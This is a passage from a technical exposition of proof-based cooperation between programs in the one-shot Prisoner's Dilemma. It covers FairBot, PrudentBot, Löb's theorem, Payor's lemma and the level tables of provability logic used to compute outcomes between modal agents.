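1. (□A → B) ∧ (□B → A), from the two source codes.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each.
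4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

The argument works without comparing the programs. It uses only half of each FairBot's formula, that the program cooperates *if* it finds the proof. The other half, that it cooperates *only* if it finds the proof, makes FairBot unexploitable.

Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Slepnev, who proved it in an unpublished draft. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, a workshop version of the same work by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, dates that draft to 2012. The idea goes back to Slepnev's post *AI cooperation in practice*, which set readers two puzzles. In the easier one, a program searches for a proof that it returns 1, and returns 1 if it finds one and 0 otherwise. This is Henkin's question again, and by Löb's theorem the program returns 1 if its search is long enough. The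 harder puzzle pitted his program A against a different program with the same kind of condition. Slepnev described this as a formal version of a strategy proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of Barasz's co-authors. Slepnev had been studying the logic for only four days and warned that his proof was probably wrong or incomplete. He posted it on the forum's wiki at a reader's request, and other readers checked it.

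### Why the outcome is cooperation

Mutual defection also satisfied P ↔ □P, so something else must determine the outcome. Barasz and colleagues attribute it to the fact that FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof of cooperation, which is exactly the implication Löb's theorem needs. FairBot's code contains no corresponding instruction to defect when it finds a proof of defection. FairBot defects only if its search fails, and PA can never prove that a search for a PA proof fails.

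We can test this explanation by reversing the program. CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. For two CupodBots, a proof that they defect makes them defect, so Löb's theorem yields a proof of mutual defection, and each player gets 1. Duclaux and colleagues explain why the two cases must mirror each other. Their formal system treats the names of the two actions alike, so exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof produces another valid proof of the same length. Exchanging the actions in both programs as well therefore exchanges them in the outcome.

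Two CupodBots get a worse outcome than two FairBots, even though CupodBot sounds more generous because it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. The payoffs don't affect the result, because neither program refers to them. The programmer has to consider them when choosing which action needs a proof.

One reader of Slepnev's post noted that if both searches fail, both programs defect and so return the same value. As a shortcut, the reader proposed adding a line that makes the program cooperate whenever its search is about to fail. But with that line, the program would cooperate in every case, including against DefectBot.

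### Programs that differ

Two FairBots can be written in different programming languages, use different comments and variable names, and search for proofs in different orders without affecting □A → B or □B → A. Barasz and colleagues add that the two programs can use different Gödel numberings, a difference that would stop two CliqueBots from cooperating.

They can even use different formal systems. Suppose FB₁ searches for proofs in a system T₁ and FB₂ in a system T₂. According to Barasz and colleagues, it is enough that some common system S meets three conditions:

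- Löb's theorem holds for S.
- T₁ and T₂ each prove everything that S proves.
- S can prove that they do.

We can then carry out the circular argument inside S. If S proves "A and B", then T₁ proves B, so FB₁ cooperates, and T₂ proves A, so FB₂ cooperates. We can formalize this reasoning in S, so S proves that if "A and B" has a proof in S, then A and B are both true. By Löb's theorem for S, S proves "A and B". The same proof is also a proof in T₁ and T₂, and both programs find it.

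T₁ and T₂ may even contradict each other. Barasz and colleagues give the example of PA+1 and PA plus □⊥, the axiom that PA is inconsistent. Both systems contain PA, and PA can prove that they do, so PA can still serve as S. The proof that the two FairBots find uses neither system's extra axiom.

*Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) nevertheless describes cooperation based on Löb's theorem as very fragile, because a small difference in proof strength can decide whether the programs cooperate. This is a concern for programs whose conditions include the failure of a proof search. For example, a program might need a proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot, which PA is too weak to provide. The concern doesn't apply to two FairBots with a common core, because adding axioms doesn't remove any proofs.

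### When a player's formal system is unsound

The FairBot that uses PA plus □⊥ gets 2 against a FairBot that uses PA+1, even though its system is unsound. Its false axiom lowers its payoff against some other opponents. One such opponent searches for a PA proof of 0 = 1 and cooperates if it finds one, and an added oracle or default rule makes it defect otherwise. The unsound FairBot proves the false statement that this opponent cooperates, so it cooperates and gets 0, while the opponent gets 3.

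An inconsistent system is worse, because it proves everything. A FairBot that relies on one cooperates with every opponent, so DefectBot always scores 3 against it. A bug in the proof checker could have the same effect if it accepted a single "proof" of 0 = 1.

An unsound proof system harms the player who uses it. FairBot's protection depends only on the soundness of its own system, so a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA is safe whatever system its opponent uses. Two FairBots can therefore cooperate without checking that each other's systems are sound.

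PA cannot prove this protection in general. Let Q be "X cooperates with FairBot". By FairBot's formula, the protection "if FairBot cooperates with X, then X cooperates with FairBot" is equivalent to □Q → Q. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only if it proves Q. So PA can prove that X won't exploit FairBot only if it can already prove that X cooperates with FairBot.

### Payor's lemma

Löb's theorem gets two FairBots to cooperate by way of ψ, a sentence that has nothing to do with the Prisoner's Dilemma. There is a shorter route for programs with a slightly different condition. Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, presented it using a lemma by James Payor:

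**If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.**

Löb's theorem starts from □x → x. Payor's lemma starts from a different implication, in which x follows from a *proof* of □x → x. Assume that PA proves this implication. Then PA proves each of these lines:

1. x → (□x → x), because if x is true, "if anything, then x" is true as well.
2. □x → □(□x → x), by necessitation and distributivity from line 1.
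3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), by necessitation from line 4.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

The proof has no ψ and does not use internal necessitation. Critch counts about 6 lines, compared with about 18 for the route through Löb's theorem. The ratio depends on how finely one divides the steps (the proof of Löb's theorem above has 13).

To use the lemma, let E be "both programs cooperate", and let each program cooperate if and only if PA proves □E → E. A program therefore cooperates if it can prove that a proof of mutual cooperation would lead to mutual cooperation. PA proves from the two source codes that both programs cooperate if □E → E is provable. This statement is □(□E → E) → E, so PA proves E by Payor's lemma. Critch states the result for a group of three, in which each member has its own formal system and E counts as proved only if all three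 systems prove it. The argument is the same for larger groups.

Commenters on the post noticed that the program could apparently satisfy the condition by proving that *no* proof of E exists, since an "if ... then" statement is true whenever its first half is false. It would then cooperate for no good reason. This can't happen if PA is consistent, because PA never proves that a sentence has no proof. More generally, if PA proves □E → E, then by Löb's theorem it proves E, and if PA is sound, E is true. The program is therefore unexploitable, although this argument uses Löb's theorem, which the proof of cooperation did not need.

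*Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (Payor, 2023) gives a condition that refers to the two players separately. Let A be "my program cooperates" and B be "the opponent cooperates". The program cooperates if and only if PA proves □A → B, that is, if PA proves that the opponent cooperates if A is provable. When the opponent is FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof of A, PA can prove □A → B directly from FairBot's code. Payor's program therefore cooperates, PA proves that it does, and FairBot finds that proof and cooperates too.

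A comment under Critch's post shows that Payor's program is also unexploitable. If A is true, then PA proves □A → B. Since A is equivalent to the existence of a proof, A can be proved in PA by checking that proof, so PA proves both A and □A. From □A and □A → B, PA proves B. If PA is sound, the opponent cooperates.

This argument may not really avoid Löb's theorem. Payor hoped to generalise to cases that the theorem does not cover, but while writing his post he noticed that his core mechanism resembles it, and he said he was now confused. He also adapted one of his constructions into a new proof of Löb's theorem. In a later note he said he still thought his constructions were better founded, but could not yet explain well why. As long as □ means provability in PA, the arguments with and without Löb's theorem differ mostly in length. PA proves □E → E exactly when it proves E, so with an unlimited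 search Critch's program behaves the same as one that searches directly for a proof of E.

Löb's theorem becomes implausible when □ means something weaker than proof, such as "has a high probability". As *Comparing Payor & Löb* explains, somebody can be nearly certain that their belief about x is accurate while giving x a low probability. But Payor's lemma needs only necessitation and distributivity, and *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) argues that a version of it holds in a logic of probabilities. A program could then perhaps cooperate based on strong evidence instead of a proof, but *Comparing Payor & Löb* does not yet give a decision procedure that would do this.

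## Working out what two such programs will do

Each match so far has needed its own argument, such as Löb's theorem for two FairBots and a chain of equivalences for FairBot against DefectBot. For a large class of programs, we can work out the outcome of any match by filling in a small table, without looking for a proof. As before, the programs search for proofs without a limit, so they need an oracle to reach their `else` branches.

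### Modal agents

FairBot's action depends only on whether PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Barasz and colleagues call a program a *modal agent* if its action depends only on which statements about its opponent's actions are provable. If p stands for "the opponent cooperates with this program" and ⊤ for a statement that is always true, four of the programs so far have these formulas:

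| Program | Cooperates if and only if |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | ⊤ |
| DefectBot | ⊥ |
| FairBot | □p |
| CupodBot | ¬□¬p |

CupodBot's formula reads "PA does not prove that the opponent defects".

A formula may also refer to how the opponent plays against other programs. PrudentBot, for instance, requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. In general, a program X is a modal agent if there are a formula φ and simpler modal agents Y₁, ..., Yₙ such that PA proves, for every opponent Z,

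[X(Z) = C] ↔ φ([Z(X) = C], [Z(Y₁) = C], ..., [Z(Yₙ) = C])

The *rank* of a modal agent makes "simpler" precise. An agent has rank 0 if its formula refers only to the opponent's action against the agent itself, as in the table above. It has rank k if the other programs in its formula all have rank below k, so PrudentBot has rank 1. Without this restriction, a program's definition could refer to a second program, whose definition refers to a third, and so on without end. Arbital's *Modal combat* instead uses "rank" for the maximum depth of nested boxes, so FairBot has rank 1 there.

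Every variable in φ must also be inside a □. Logicians call such a formula *fully modalized*. FairBot's formula □p is fully modalized, but p alone is not, so "cooperate if and only if the opponent cooperates" does not define a modal agent.

### Why there is exactly one outcome

To work out a match, we combine the two programs' formulas. For two FairBots, let A be "the first cooperates" and B be "the second cooperates". Then A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. Substituting the second formula into the first gives A ↔ □□A, so A is equivalent to a statement about its own provability. We need to know whether such an equivalence has exactly one solution.

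We can answer both questions with the *Gödel–Löb provability logic*, or GL. Its formulas contain only variables, the usual connectives ("and", "or", "not", "if ... then") and the box. It has the ordinary laws for the connectives, the rules of necessitation and distributivity, and Löb's theorem as an axiom, □(□P → P) → □P. If GL proves a formula, then PA proves every sentence we get by replacing the variables with sentences of arithmetic. We can therefore reason about provability without writing out Gödel numbers.

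Barasz and colleagues use two theorems about GL. Both apply to any formula φ(p) in which every p stands inside a box:

- *Fixed-point theorem.* There is a formula ψ that does not contain p, such that GL proves ψ ↔ φ(ψ).
- *Uniqueness theorem.* Any two solutions are equivalent, and PA can prove that they are.

For example, Gödel's undecidable sentence G satisfies G ↔ ¬□G. The solution is ¬□⊥, so PA proves that G is equivalent to the consistency of PA. Henkin's sentence P satisfies P ↔ □P, and the solution is ⊤.

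P cannot be equivalent to ⊥, which rules out mutual defection. P ↔ □P also seemed to allow that outcome, with P false and unprovable. But PA proves P ↔ □P from FairBot's source code, so for ⊥ to be a second solution, PA would also have to prove ⊥ ↔ □⊥. This formula is equivalent to the consistency of PA, which is true but not provable in PA.

The box is essential here. Every sentence solves p ↔ p, and none solves p ↔ ¬p.

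Barasz and colleagues use these theorems to show that, for any two modal agents, PA proves each agent's action equivalent to a particular sentence built from boxes, connectives and ⊥. That sentence depends only on the formulas of the two agents and of any simpler agents they refer to. If there are simpler agents, we have to work out side matches first. Each side match replaces one of the two players with an agent of lower rank, so this process ends.

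### Filling in the table

A table is an easier way to look for the solution than manipulating formulas. Its rows are levels, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. It has a column for each box in the match, including boxes inside other boxes, and a column for each program's action.

1. At level 0, mark every □P as true.
2. Use the programs' formulas to work out their actions at that level.
3. At the next level, mark □P as true if P is true at all lower levels, and otherwise as false. Then repeat step 2.
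4. Stop when two successive rows are the same. The actions in the last row are the actions the programs take.

Step 1 follows from the same rule as step 3. There are no levels below 0, so P is trivially true at all of them.

The value of each box depends only on the rows above it, so the circular definitions cause no difficulty. Every variable must be inside a box because a variable outside one would need a value from the row we are still filling in.

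The rows of the table always stop changing eventually. Once □P becomes false, it stays false, because P was false at a lower level. Each box can therefore change only once, and a match has finitely many boxes. Once two successive rows are the same, all later rows are the same too.

Deciding when to stop requires checking the columns for nested boxes as well as the action. Consider a program that ignores its opponent and cooperates if and only if ¬□□□⊥ is true. It plays D at levels 0, 1 and 2, and C from level 3 on. Someone who watched only the action would see D repeat and stop too early, even though the column for □⊥ changes at level 1 and the column for □□⊥ changes at level 2.

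The table also shows which system can prove the result. PA proves a statement if it is true at every level, and PA+n proves it if it is true from level n on.

#### FairBot against FairBot

Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". The first cooperates if □B is true, and the second if □A is true.

| Level | □A | □B | First FairBot | Second FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
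| 0 | true | true | C | C |
| 1 | true | true | C | C |

At level 0, both boxes are true, so A and B are true and both programs cooperate. Both boxes are therefore still true at level 1. The two rows are the same, so both programs cooperate at every level, and PA proves that they do. Each player gets 2, as we found with Löb's theorem.

#### FairBot against DefectBot

Let B be "DefectBot cooperates with FairBot", which is false at every level.

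| Level | □B | FairBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | C | D |
| 1 | false | D | D |
| 2 | false | D | D |

At level 0, □B is true even though B is false, and FairBot cooperates. At level 1, □B is false because B is false at level 0, so FairBot defects. Nothing changes at higher levels, and both players get 1.

"FairBot defects" is false at level 0 but true from level 1 on, so PA+1 proves it and PA does not, as we found earlier.

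#### FairBot against CupodBot

Let A be "FairBot cooperates with CupodBot" and B be "CupodBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot cooperates if □B is true, and CupodBot cooperates if □¬A is false.

| Level | □B | □¬A | FairBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | C | D |
| 1 | false | false | D | C |
| 2 | false | false | D | C |

CupodBot defects at level 0, so B is false there and □B is false from level 1 on. FairBot cooperates at level 0, so ¬A is false there and □¬A is false from level 1 on. The table settles with FairBot defecting and CupodBot cooperating, so FairBot's player gets 3 and CupodBot's player gets 0. PA+1 proves this outcome. Duclaux and colleagues show that the programs take these same actions under any common limit on proof length.

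We can check the result without the table. FairBot searches for a PA proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot cooperates only if its own search fails. CupodBot searches for a PA proof that FairBot defects, and FairBot defects only if its own search fails. PA never proves that a search for a PA proof fails, so neither program finds a proof. Both take their `else` branches, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

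### What the levels stand for

At level 0, every □P is true, including □⊥, so this level describes the case in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. FairBot would then find a "proof" that DefectBot cooperates, and would cooperate with DefectBot, as the second table shows.

By the rule for boxes, □⊥ is true only at level 0, □□⊥ only at levels 0 and 1, and so on. □□⊥ means that PA+1 is inconsistent, so level 1 is the case where PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. In general, level n is the case where PA+n is the first inconsistent system in the series PA, PA+1, PA+2, ...

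Presumably none of these cases is real, but PA cannot rule out any of them, so it cannot prove a statement that is false at some level. If a statement about the actions in these matches is true at every level, GL proves it, and so does PA.

PA+n rules out all the levels below n. For example, the extra axioms of PA+2 include ¬□□⊥, which is false at levels 0 and 1. Suppose P is true from level 2 on. Then "if ¬□□⊥, then P" is true at every level, so PA proves this statement. PA+2 also has ¬□□⊥ as an axiom, so it proves P.

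This is also why we take the actions from the last row. If the table stops changing from level n on, PA+n proves that the programs take those actions, so they do take them as long as PA+n is sound.

LaVictoire and colleagues note that for any two of the agents they define, some system PA+n can prove what each does against the other. The same is true of any two modal agents, because their table always stops changing at some level.

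We can also use the levels to find the sentence that the fixed-point theorem guarantees exists. FairBot's action against CupodBot is C at level 0 and D at every later level, just as □⊥ is true at level 0 and false at every later level. FairBot therefore cooperates with CupodBot if and only if PA is inconsistent, as it does with DefectBot. Logicians call such levels the *worlds* of a *Kripke frame*, after the philosopher Saul Kripke.

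### Different conditions with the same formula

Some programs have conditions that also mention the program's own action. Barasz and colleagues prove that this makes no practical difference, because the fixed-point theorem lets us rewrite any such condition without mentioning that action.

Payor's program is an example. Its condition is A ↔ □(□A → B), where A is "this program cooperates" and B is "the opponent cooperates". We can check that □B is a solution for A by substituting it on both sides, which gives □B ↔ □(□□B → B). Both directions hold:

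- If PA proves B, then it proves "if anything, then B", and so it proves □□B → B.
- If PA proves □□B → B, then it also proves □B → B, since □B implies □□B. By Löb's theorem, it proves B.

By uniqueness, A is equivalent to □B, which is FairBot's formula. Payor's program therefore takes the same action as FairBot against every modal agent.

A post titled *Is there only one FairBot?* notes this and reports that a definition by Slepnev comes to the same thing. It suggests that perhaps every rank-0 modal agent that is unexploitable and cooperates with itself has a formula equivalent to FairBot's. This is not quite right under Barasz and colleagues' definition of rank. A counterexample is the program with the formula □□p, which cooperates if and only if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. The program is unexploitable if PA is sound, and a table shows that it cooperates with itself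 at every level. But its action against DefectBot settles only at level 2, while FairBot's settles at level 1. This affects its payoff against PrudentBot, which looks for a PA+1 proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot finds such a proof for FairBot but not for the □□p program.

### Behavioural equivalence

Barasz and colleagues call two programs *behaviourally equivalent* if, for every opponent, PA proves that both programs take the same action against it. They prove that a modal agent acts the same way against any two behaviourally equivalent opponents, because its formula refers to the opponent only through the opponent's actions. Replacing the opponent with a behaviourally equivalent one replaces each of those actions with a provably equivalent one, so the modal agent's own action stays the same.

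CliqueBot fails this test, so it is not a modal agent. Suppose a program stores CliqueBot's text and cooperates if and only if its opponent's source code matches that text. The program is behaviourally equivalent to CliqueBot because the two do the same thing against every opponent. But its own text differs from CliqueBot's, so CliqueBot defects against it while cooperating with a copy of itself. The program cooperates with CliqueBot, so its player gets 0 and CliqueBot's player gets 3.

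Two behaviourally equivalent programs can get different payoffs if their opponent is not a modal agent. JustBot, another program that Barasz and colleagues define, cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with *FairBot*. This is exactly FairBot's condition, so JustBot and FairBot are behaviourally equivalent. Now let each play a program that cooperates with FairBot's exact text and defects against everything else:

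- FairBot finds a proof that this opponent cooperates with it. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2.
- JustBot finds the same proof and cooperates too. But the opponent defects, because JustBot's text is not FairBot's. JustBot's player gets 0, and the other player gets 3.

JustBot is therefore exploitable, although no modal agent can exploit it. A modal agent takes the same action against JustBot as against FairBot, and FairBot is unexploitable.

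### Conditions without a box

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge studied programs whose conditions refer directly to what the other player does, rather than to what is provable about it. They draw on *model checking*, which automatically tests whether a system satisfies a condition. They represent each program as a decision tree with a condition on every branch. An outcome is *coherent* if the condition for taking each action in it is met.

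Their examples for a single Prisoner's Dilemma include these, with player 1's action first in each outcome:

| Player 1 cooperates if and only if | Player 2 cooperates if and only if | Coherent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| player 2 cooperates | player 1 cooperates | CC, DD |
| player 2 cooperates | player 1 defects | none |
| both cooperate | at least one cooperates | CC, DC, DD |
| player 1 cooperates | player 2 cooperates | CC, CD, DC, DD |

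In the last row, each player's condition refers only to that player's own action, so either action is consistent with the player's rule. A program that cooperates if and only if it defects has no consistent outcome against any opponent.

This approach has some of FairBot's advantages. A player who cooperates if and only if the opponent does can never get 0 in a coherent outcome, and the condition can be worded in any equivalent way. But the programs alone do not always determine what happens. Van der Hoek and colleagues do not regard this as an objection, and compare it to the fact that a game may have several Nash equilibria or none. For Barasz and colleagues, it means that the approach does not provide the algorithm they want, because a submitted program must return one action and a list of coherent outcomes does not always determine which one. Even finding out whether a coherent outcome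 exists is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

Adding boxes always gives one outcome. Take the pair with no coherent outcome, in which player 1 copies player 2 and player 2 does the opposite of player 1. If each program needs a proof before it cooperates, player 1's program is FairBot, and player 2's program cooperates if and only if PA proves that FairBot defects. With A for "FairBot cooperates" and B for "player 2's program cooperates", the table is:

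| Level | □B | □¬A | FairBot | Player 2's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | C | C |
| 1 | true | false | C | D |
| 2 | false | false | D | D |
| 3 | false | false | D | D |

Both programs defect, and PA+2 proves it. Player 2's program therefore no longer does the opposite of FairBot. This isn't a contradiction, because the program cooperates only if PA proves that FairBot defects, and no such proof exists.

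Another way to add a box to "do the opposite" is to have player 2's program defect if PA proves that FairBot cooperates, and cooperate otherwise. The table again settles at level 2, but now FairBot defects and player 2's program cooperates, so player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 0.

### Checking the results by computer

A computer can fill in these tables because the work is mechanical. Barasz and colleagues checked their paper's results with a program that two of them wrote and published on GitHub as klao/provability. The workshop version by LaVictoire and colleagues describes a Haskell program that efficiently calculates the actions of two agents defined in provability logic. Such a program relies on the theorems about GL instead of searching for proofs in PA, so a mistake in those theorems or in its own code could produce a wrong answer.

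A proof assistant can check the theorems themselves. In 2026, A. M. Berns published *Formalized Agent Foundations*, a library for the proof assistant Lean. According to Duclaux and colleagues, the library formalises the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues, whose proof searches are unlimited. It does not measure proof length or include an evaluator to run the programs, so it does not cover programs that stop searching after a fixed number of symbols.

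## Choosing what must be proved before cooperating

### FairBot against CooperateBot

PA has a short proof that CooperateBot cooperates, so FairBot cooperates too and both players get 2. FairBot's player could have gotten 3 by defecting, because CooperateBot cooperates with defectors too. Barasz and colleagues regard this as FairBot's main fault.

They expect some readers to see it as a virtue that FairBot cooperates with programs that trust it blindly, but they think such readers are treating programs too much like people. They ask us to imagine someone with a common cold who is deciding whether to go out. She would rather stay at home and infect nobody. The virus also has a "choice", since it could mutate and make her ill enough to need a hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting a full outbreak. She knows that it almost certainly won't. If we assign payoffs to these options,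 she is in a Prisoner's Dilemma and the virus is a CooperateBot. To "cooperate" with it, she would have to go out and infect her friends in return for the virus not making her sicker.

Barasz and colleagues admit that the example is facetious. Their serious point is that agents in the world aren't labeled, so we can describe almost anything as a CooperateBot in some Prisoner's Dilemma. In the post announcing their paper, LaVictoire adds that a program should not make concessions to rocks that happened not to fall on it.

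Kindness towards the opponent is not an objection to this argument, because the payoffs already include everything the player cares about. LaVictoire and colleagues note that if the patient cared about viruses as much as about her healthy friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Similarly, if exploiting a trusting opponent would cause a player more than one unit of regret, the player's payoff for doing so isn't really 3.

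A better objection is that in a program game, somebody chose to submit CooperateBot. LaVictoire and colleagues concede that one might well negotiate with a virus that could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly. CooperateBot's owner can make such predictions even though CooperateBot can't. An owner who expects to meet FairBots can submit CooperateBot and get 2 without searching for any proofs. An owner who expects to meet programs that exploit CooperateBot would do better to submit FairBot. So a program can gain the extra unit by exploiting CooperateBot only when CooperateBot's owner has guessed wrong about which programs it will meet.

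This doesn't show that taking the extra unit is a mistake. A program that exploits CooperateBot and cooperates with FairBot gets 3 from the owners who guess wrong and 2 from the others. This policy hurts the program only if other programs punish it for exploiting CooperateBot, which they can do because they can read its source code.

Critch and colleagues suggest that, in a population of programs, PrudentBots could drive CooperateBots out of existence by exploiting them, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive. For example, suppose a third of the programs are CooperateBots, a third DefectBots and a third FairBots, and each program meets all three kinds equally often. The first row below gives the average payoffs, and the second gives them with PrudentBots in place of the FairBots.

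| Third kind of program | CooperateBot's average | DefectBot's average | Third kind's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| PrudentBot | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2 |

FairBot's average score ties DefectBot's, while PrudentBot's is higher than DefectBot's. DefectBot scores more than 1 only against CooperateBots, so once they are gone, it scores 1 in every match. These averages leave out the computation needed to search for proofs, which Critch and colleagues think a study of such populations should include.

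Anyone who objects to exploitation as such should also object to FairBot, which exploits CupodBot for a payoff of 3. Critch and colleagues prove that CupodBot never exploits an opponent, because it defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

### PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues wanted an unexploitable program that cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot. LaVictoire had earlier described a program called Masquerade that came close, but it did not cooperate with the original FairBot. According to his post, the group found nothing better until two of them had written the software that works out matches between modal agents. They then found PrudentBot:

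```
PrudentBot(opponent_source):
    if PA proves "opponent cooperates with PrudentBot"
       and PA+1 proves "opponent defects against DefectBot":
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

The first condition is FairBot's, and it makes PrudentBot unexploitable if PA is sound. The second excludes opponents that cooperate even with DefectBot, since PrudentBot doesn't need to cooperate to get their cooperation.

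To write the second condition as a formula, we use the fact that PA+1 proves a statement P exactly when PA proves ¬□⊥ → P. For any opponent X, let

- B be "X cooperates with PrudentBot",
- E be "if PA is consistent, X defects against DefectBot", or ¬□⊥ → [X(DB) = D].

PrudentBot cooperates with X if and only if □B ∧ □E. We can fill in the tables level by level as before, adding a column for the □⊥ inside E.

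Against DefectBot, B is false at every level. E is true at every level, because DefectBot defects against its own copy.

| Level | □⊥ | □B | □E | PrudentBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | C | D |
| 1 | false | false | true | D | D |
| 2 | false | false | true | D | D |

Both programs defect, and each player gets 1. PrudentBot's action settles at level 1, so PA+1 proves that it defects against DefectBot.

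CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so E is true only at level 0, where its "if" part is false.

| Level | □⊥ | □B | □E | PrudentBot | CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | C | C |
| 1 | false | true | true | C | C |
| 2 | false | true | false | D | C |
| 3 | false | true | false | D | C |

PrudentBot defects, and its player gets 3. PA+2 proves this, but PA+1 does not.

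As we found earlier, FairBot defects against DefectBot from level 1 on, so E is true at every level when PrudentBot plays FairBot. Let A be "PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot".

| Level | □⊥ | □B | □E | □A | PrudentBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true | C | C |
| 1 | false | true | true | true | C | C |
| 2 | false | true | true | true | C | C |

When □E is always true, PrudentBot's formula reduces to FairBot's. Both players then cooperate by Löb's theorem, as two FairBots do, and each gets 2.

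When PrudentBot plays a copy of itself, the side match is the one in the first table. PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0 and defects from level 1 on, so E is again true at every level. Let A be "the first copy cooperates" and B be "the second copy cooperates".

| Level | □⊥ | □A | □B | □E | First PrudentBot | Second PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true | C | C |
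| 1 | false | true | true | true | C | C |
| 2 | false | true | true | true | C | C |

Both copies cooperate, and each player gets 2.

### Why the second proof needs a stronger system

Suppose a variant of PrudentBot searched in PA for both proofs. Against FairBot, the variant would need a PA proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot. Such a proof would amount to a PA proof that PA is consistent, so the search fails. In the table, F is "FairBot defects against DefectBot", A is "the variant cooperates with FairBot" and B is "FairBot cooperates with the variant".

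| Level | □B | □F | □A | Variant | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | C | C |
| 1 | true | false | true | D | C |
| 2 | true | false | false | D | D |
| 3 | false | false | false | D | D |
| 4 | false | false | false | D | D |

Each player gets 1 instead of 2. The variant also defects against its own copy, because its action against DefectBot depends on the consistency of PA, just as FairBot's does. It still exploits CooperateBot but loses the cooperation that made FairBot worth improving.

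Searching in PA+1 for both proofs would restore cooperation with FairBot but not with a copy of the program itself. A program that searches in PA+1 for a proof of cooperation defects against DefectBot only because PA+1 is consistent, and PA+1 can't prove its own consistency. A program must therefore use a stronger system for the proof of defection against DefectBot than for the proof of cooperation if it is to recognise that its copy defects against DefectBot.

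Barasz and colleagues add that the system used for the second proof can be much stronger. For instance, PrudentBot finds no PA+1 proof that the □□p program defects against DefectBot, so each player gets 1 in their match. If PrudentBot searched for the second proof in PA+2, it would find one, and each player would get 2. This change doesn't make PrudentBot exploitable, because it still needs a PA proof that its opponent cooperates with it. PrudentBot would also still defect against CooperateBot, since no sound system proves that CooperateBot defects.

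### Why the condition has to mention a third program

PrudentBot's condition refers to a separate match between its opponent and DefectBot. FairBot's condition is simpler because it refers only to the opponent's action against FairBot itself. Barasz and colleagues prove that no modal agent with this simpler kind of condition (rank 0 in their terms) can both achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot.

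Let X be such a program, and let φ(p) be its formula, where p stands for "the opponent cooperates with X".

1. Against CooperateBot, p is always true, so PA proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot if and only if φ(⊤).
2. FairBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. If we write A for "X cooperates with FairBot", PA proves A ↔ φ(□A).
3. Suppose X and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof, so PA proves A.
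4. PA can check that proof, so it also proves □A. It therefore proves that □A is equivalent to ⊤, and that φ(□A) is equivalent to φ(⊤).
5. By steps 1 and 2, PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot if and only if it cooperates with CooperateBot. Since PA proves A, it proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot.

If PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA proves that FairBot cooperates with X. CooperateBot also provably cooperates with X, so a condition that checks only for provable cooperation with X can't tell FairBot and CooperateBot apart. PrudentBot's second condition distinguishes them by how they treat DefectBot.

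### No condition is best against everyone

No program gets the highest possible payoff against every opponent. For any program X, an opponent can defect against X and cooperate with every program whose text differs from X's. X then gets at most 1, while DefectBot gets 3. If X is DefectBot itself, a copy of DefectBot with an added comment gets 3. Barasz and colleagues point out that an opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program's code.

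Luca Anderlini in 1990 and David Canning in 1992 published impossibility results about optimal play between Turing machines that read each other's code. Barasz and colleagues say their own findings echo these results. They then ask whether a program could at least be optimal among modal agents, which can't respond to a program's exact text, and find three obstacles.

TrollBot illustrates the first. It cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with *DefectBot*, so a program has to accept 0 against DefectBot to get TrollBot's cooperation. CooperateBot therefore gets 2 from TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot get 1 each. Arbital concludes that no unexploitable program can get the cooperation of every opponent that cooperates with at least one program. TrollBot also defects against its own copy, because TrollBot defects against DefectBot.

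We can build a similar opponent for any two modal agents X and Y that act differently against some modal agent W. Suppose X cooperates with W and Y defects. Some system PA+n proves both facts. A program that cooperates exactly when PA+n proves that its opponent cooperates with W will cooperate with X and defect against Y. If we replace "cooperates with W" with "defects against W", the program will cooperate with Y and defect against X. So for any two such agents, each gets a higher payoff than the other against some opponent.

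Arbital's claim that PrudentBot dominates FairBot is therefore wrong if "dominates" means doing at least as well against every opponent. A counterexample is a version of FairBot that also requires a PA proof that its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. This program is unexploitable and cooperates with a copy of itself, and an owner who wanted to protect simple cooperators might well submit it. FairBot gets 2 against it, but PrudentBot gets 1. PrudentBot scores one more than FairBot against each CooperateBot and one less against each copy of this program, so the better choice depends on which opponent is more common.

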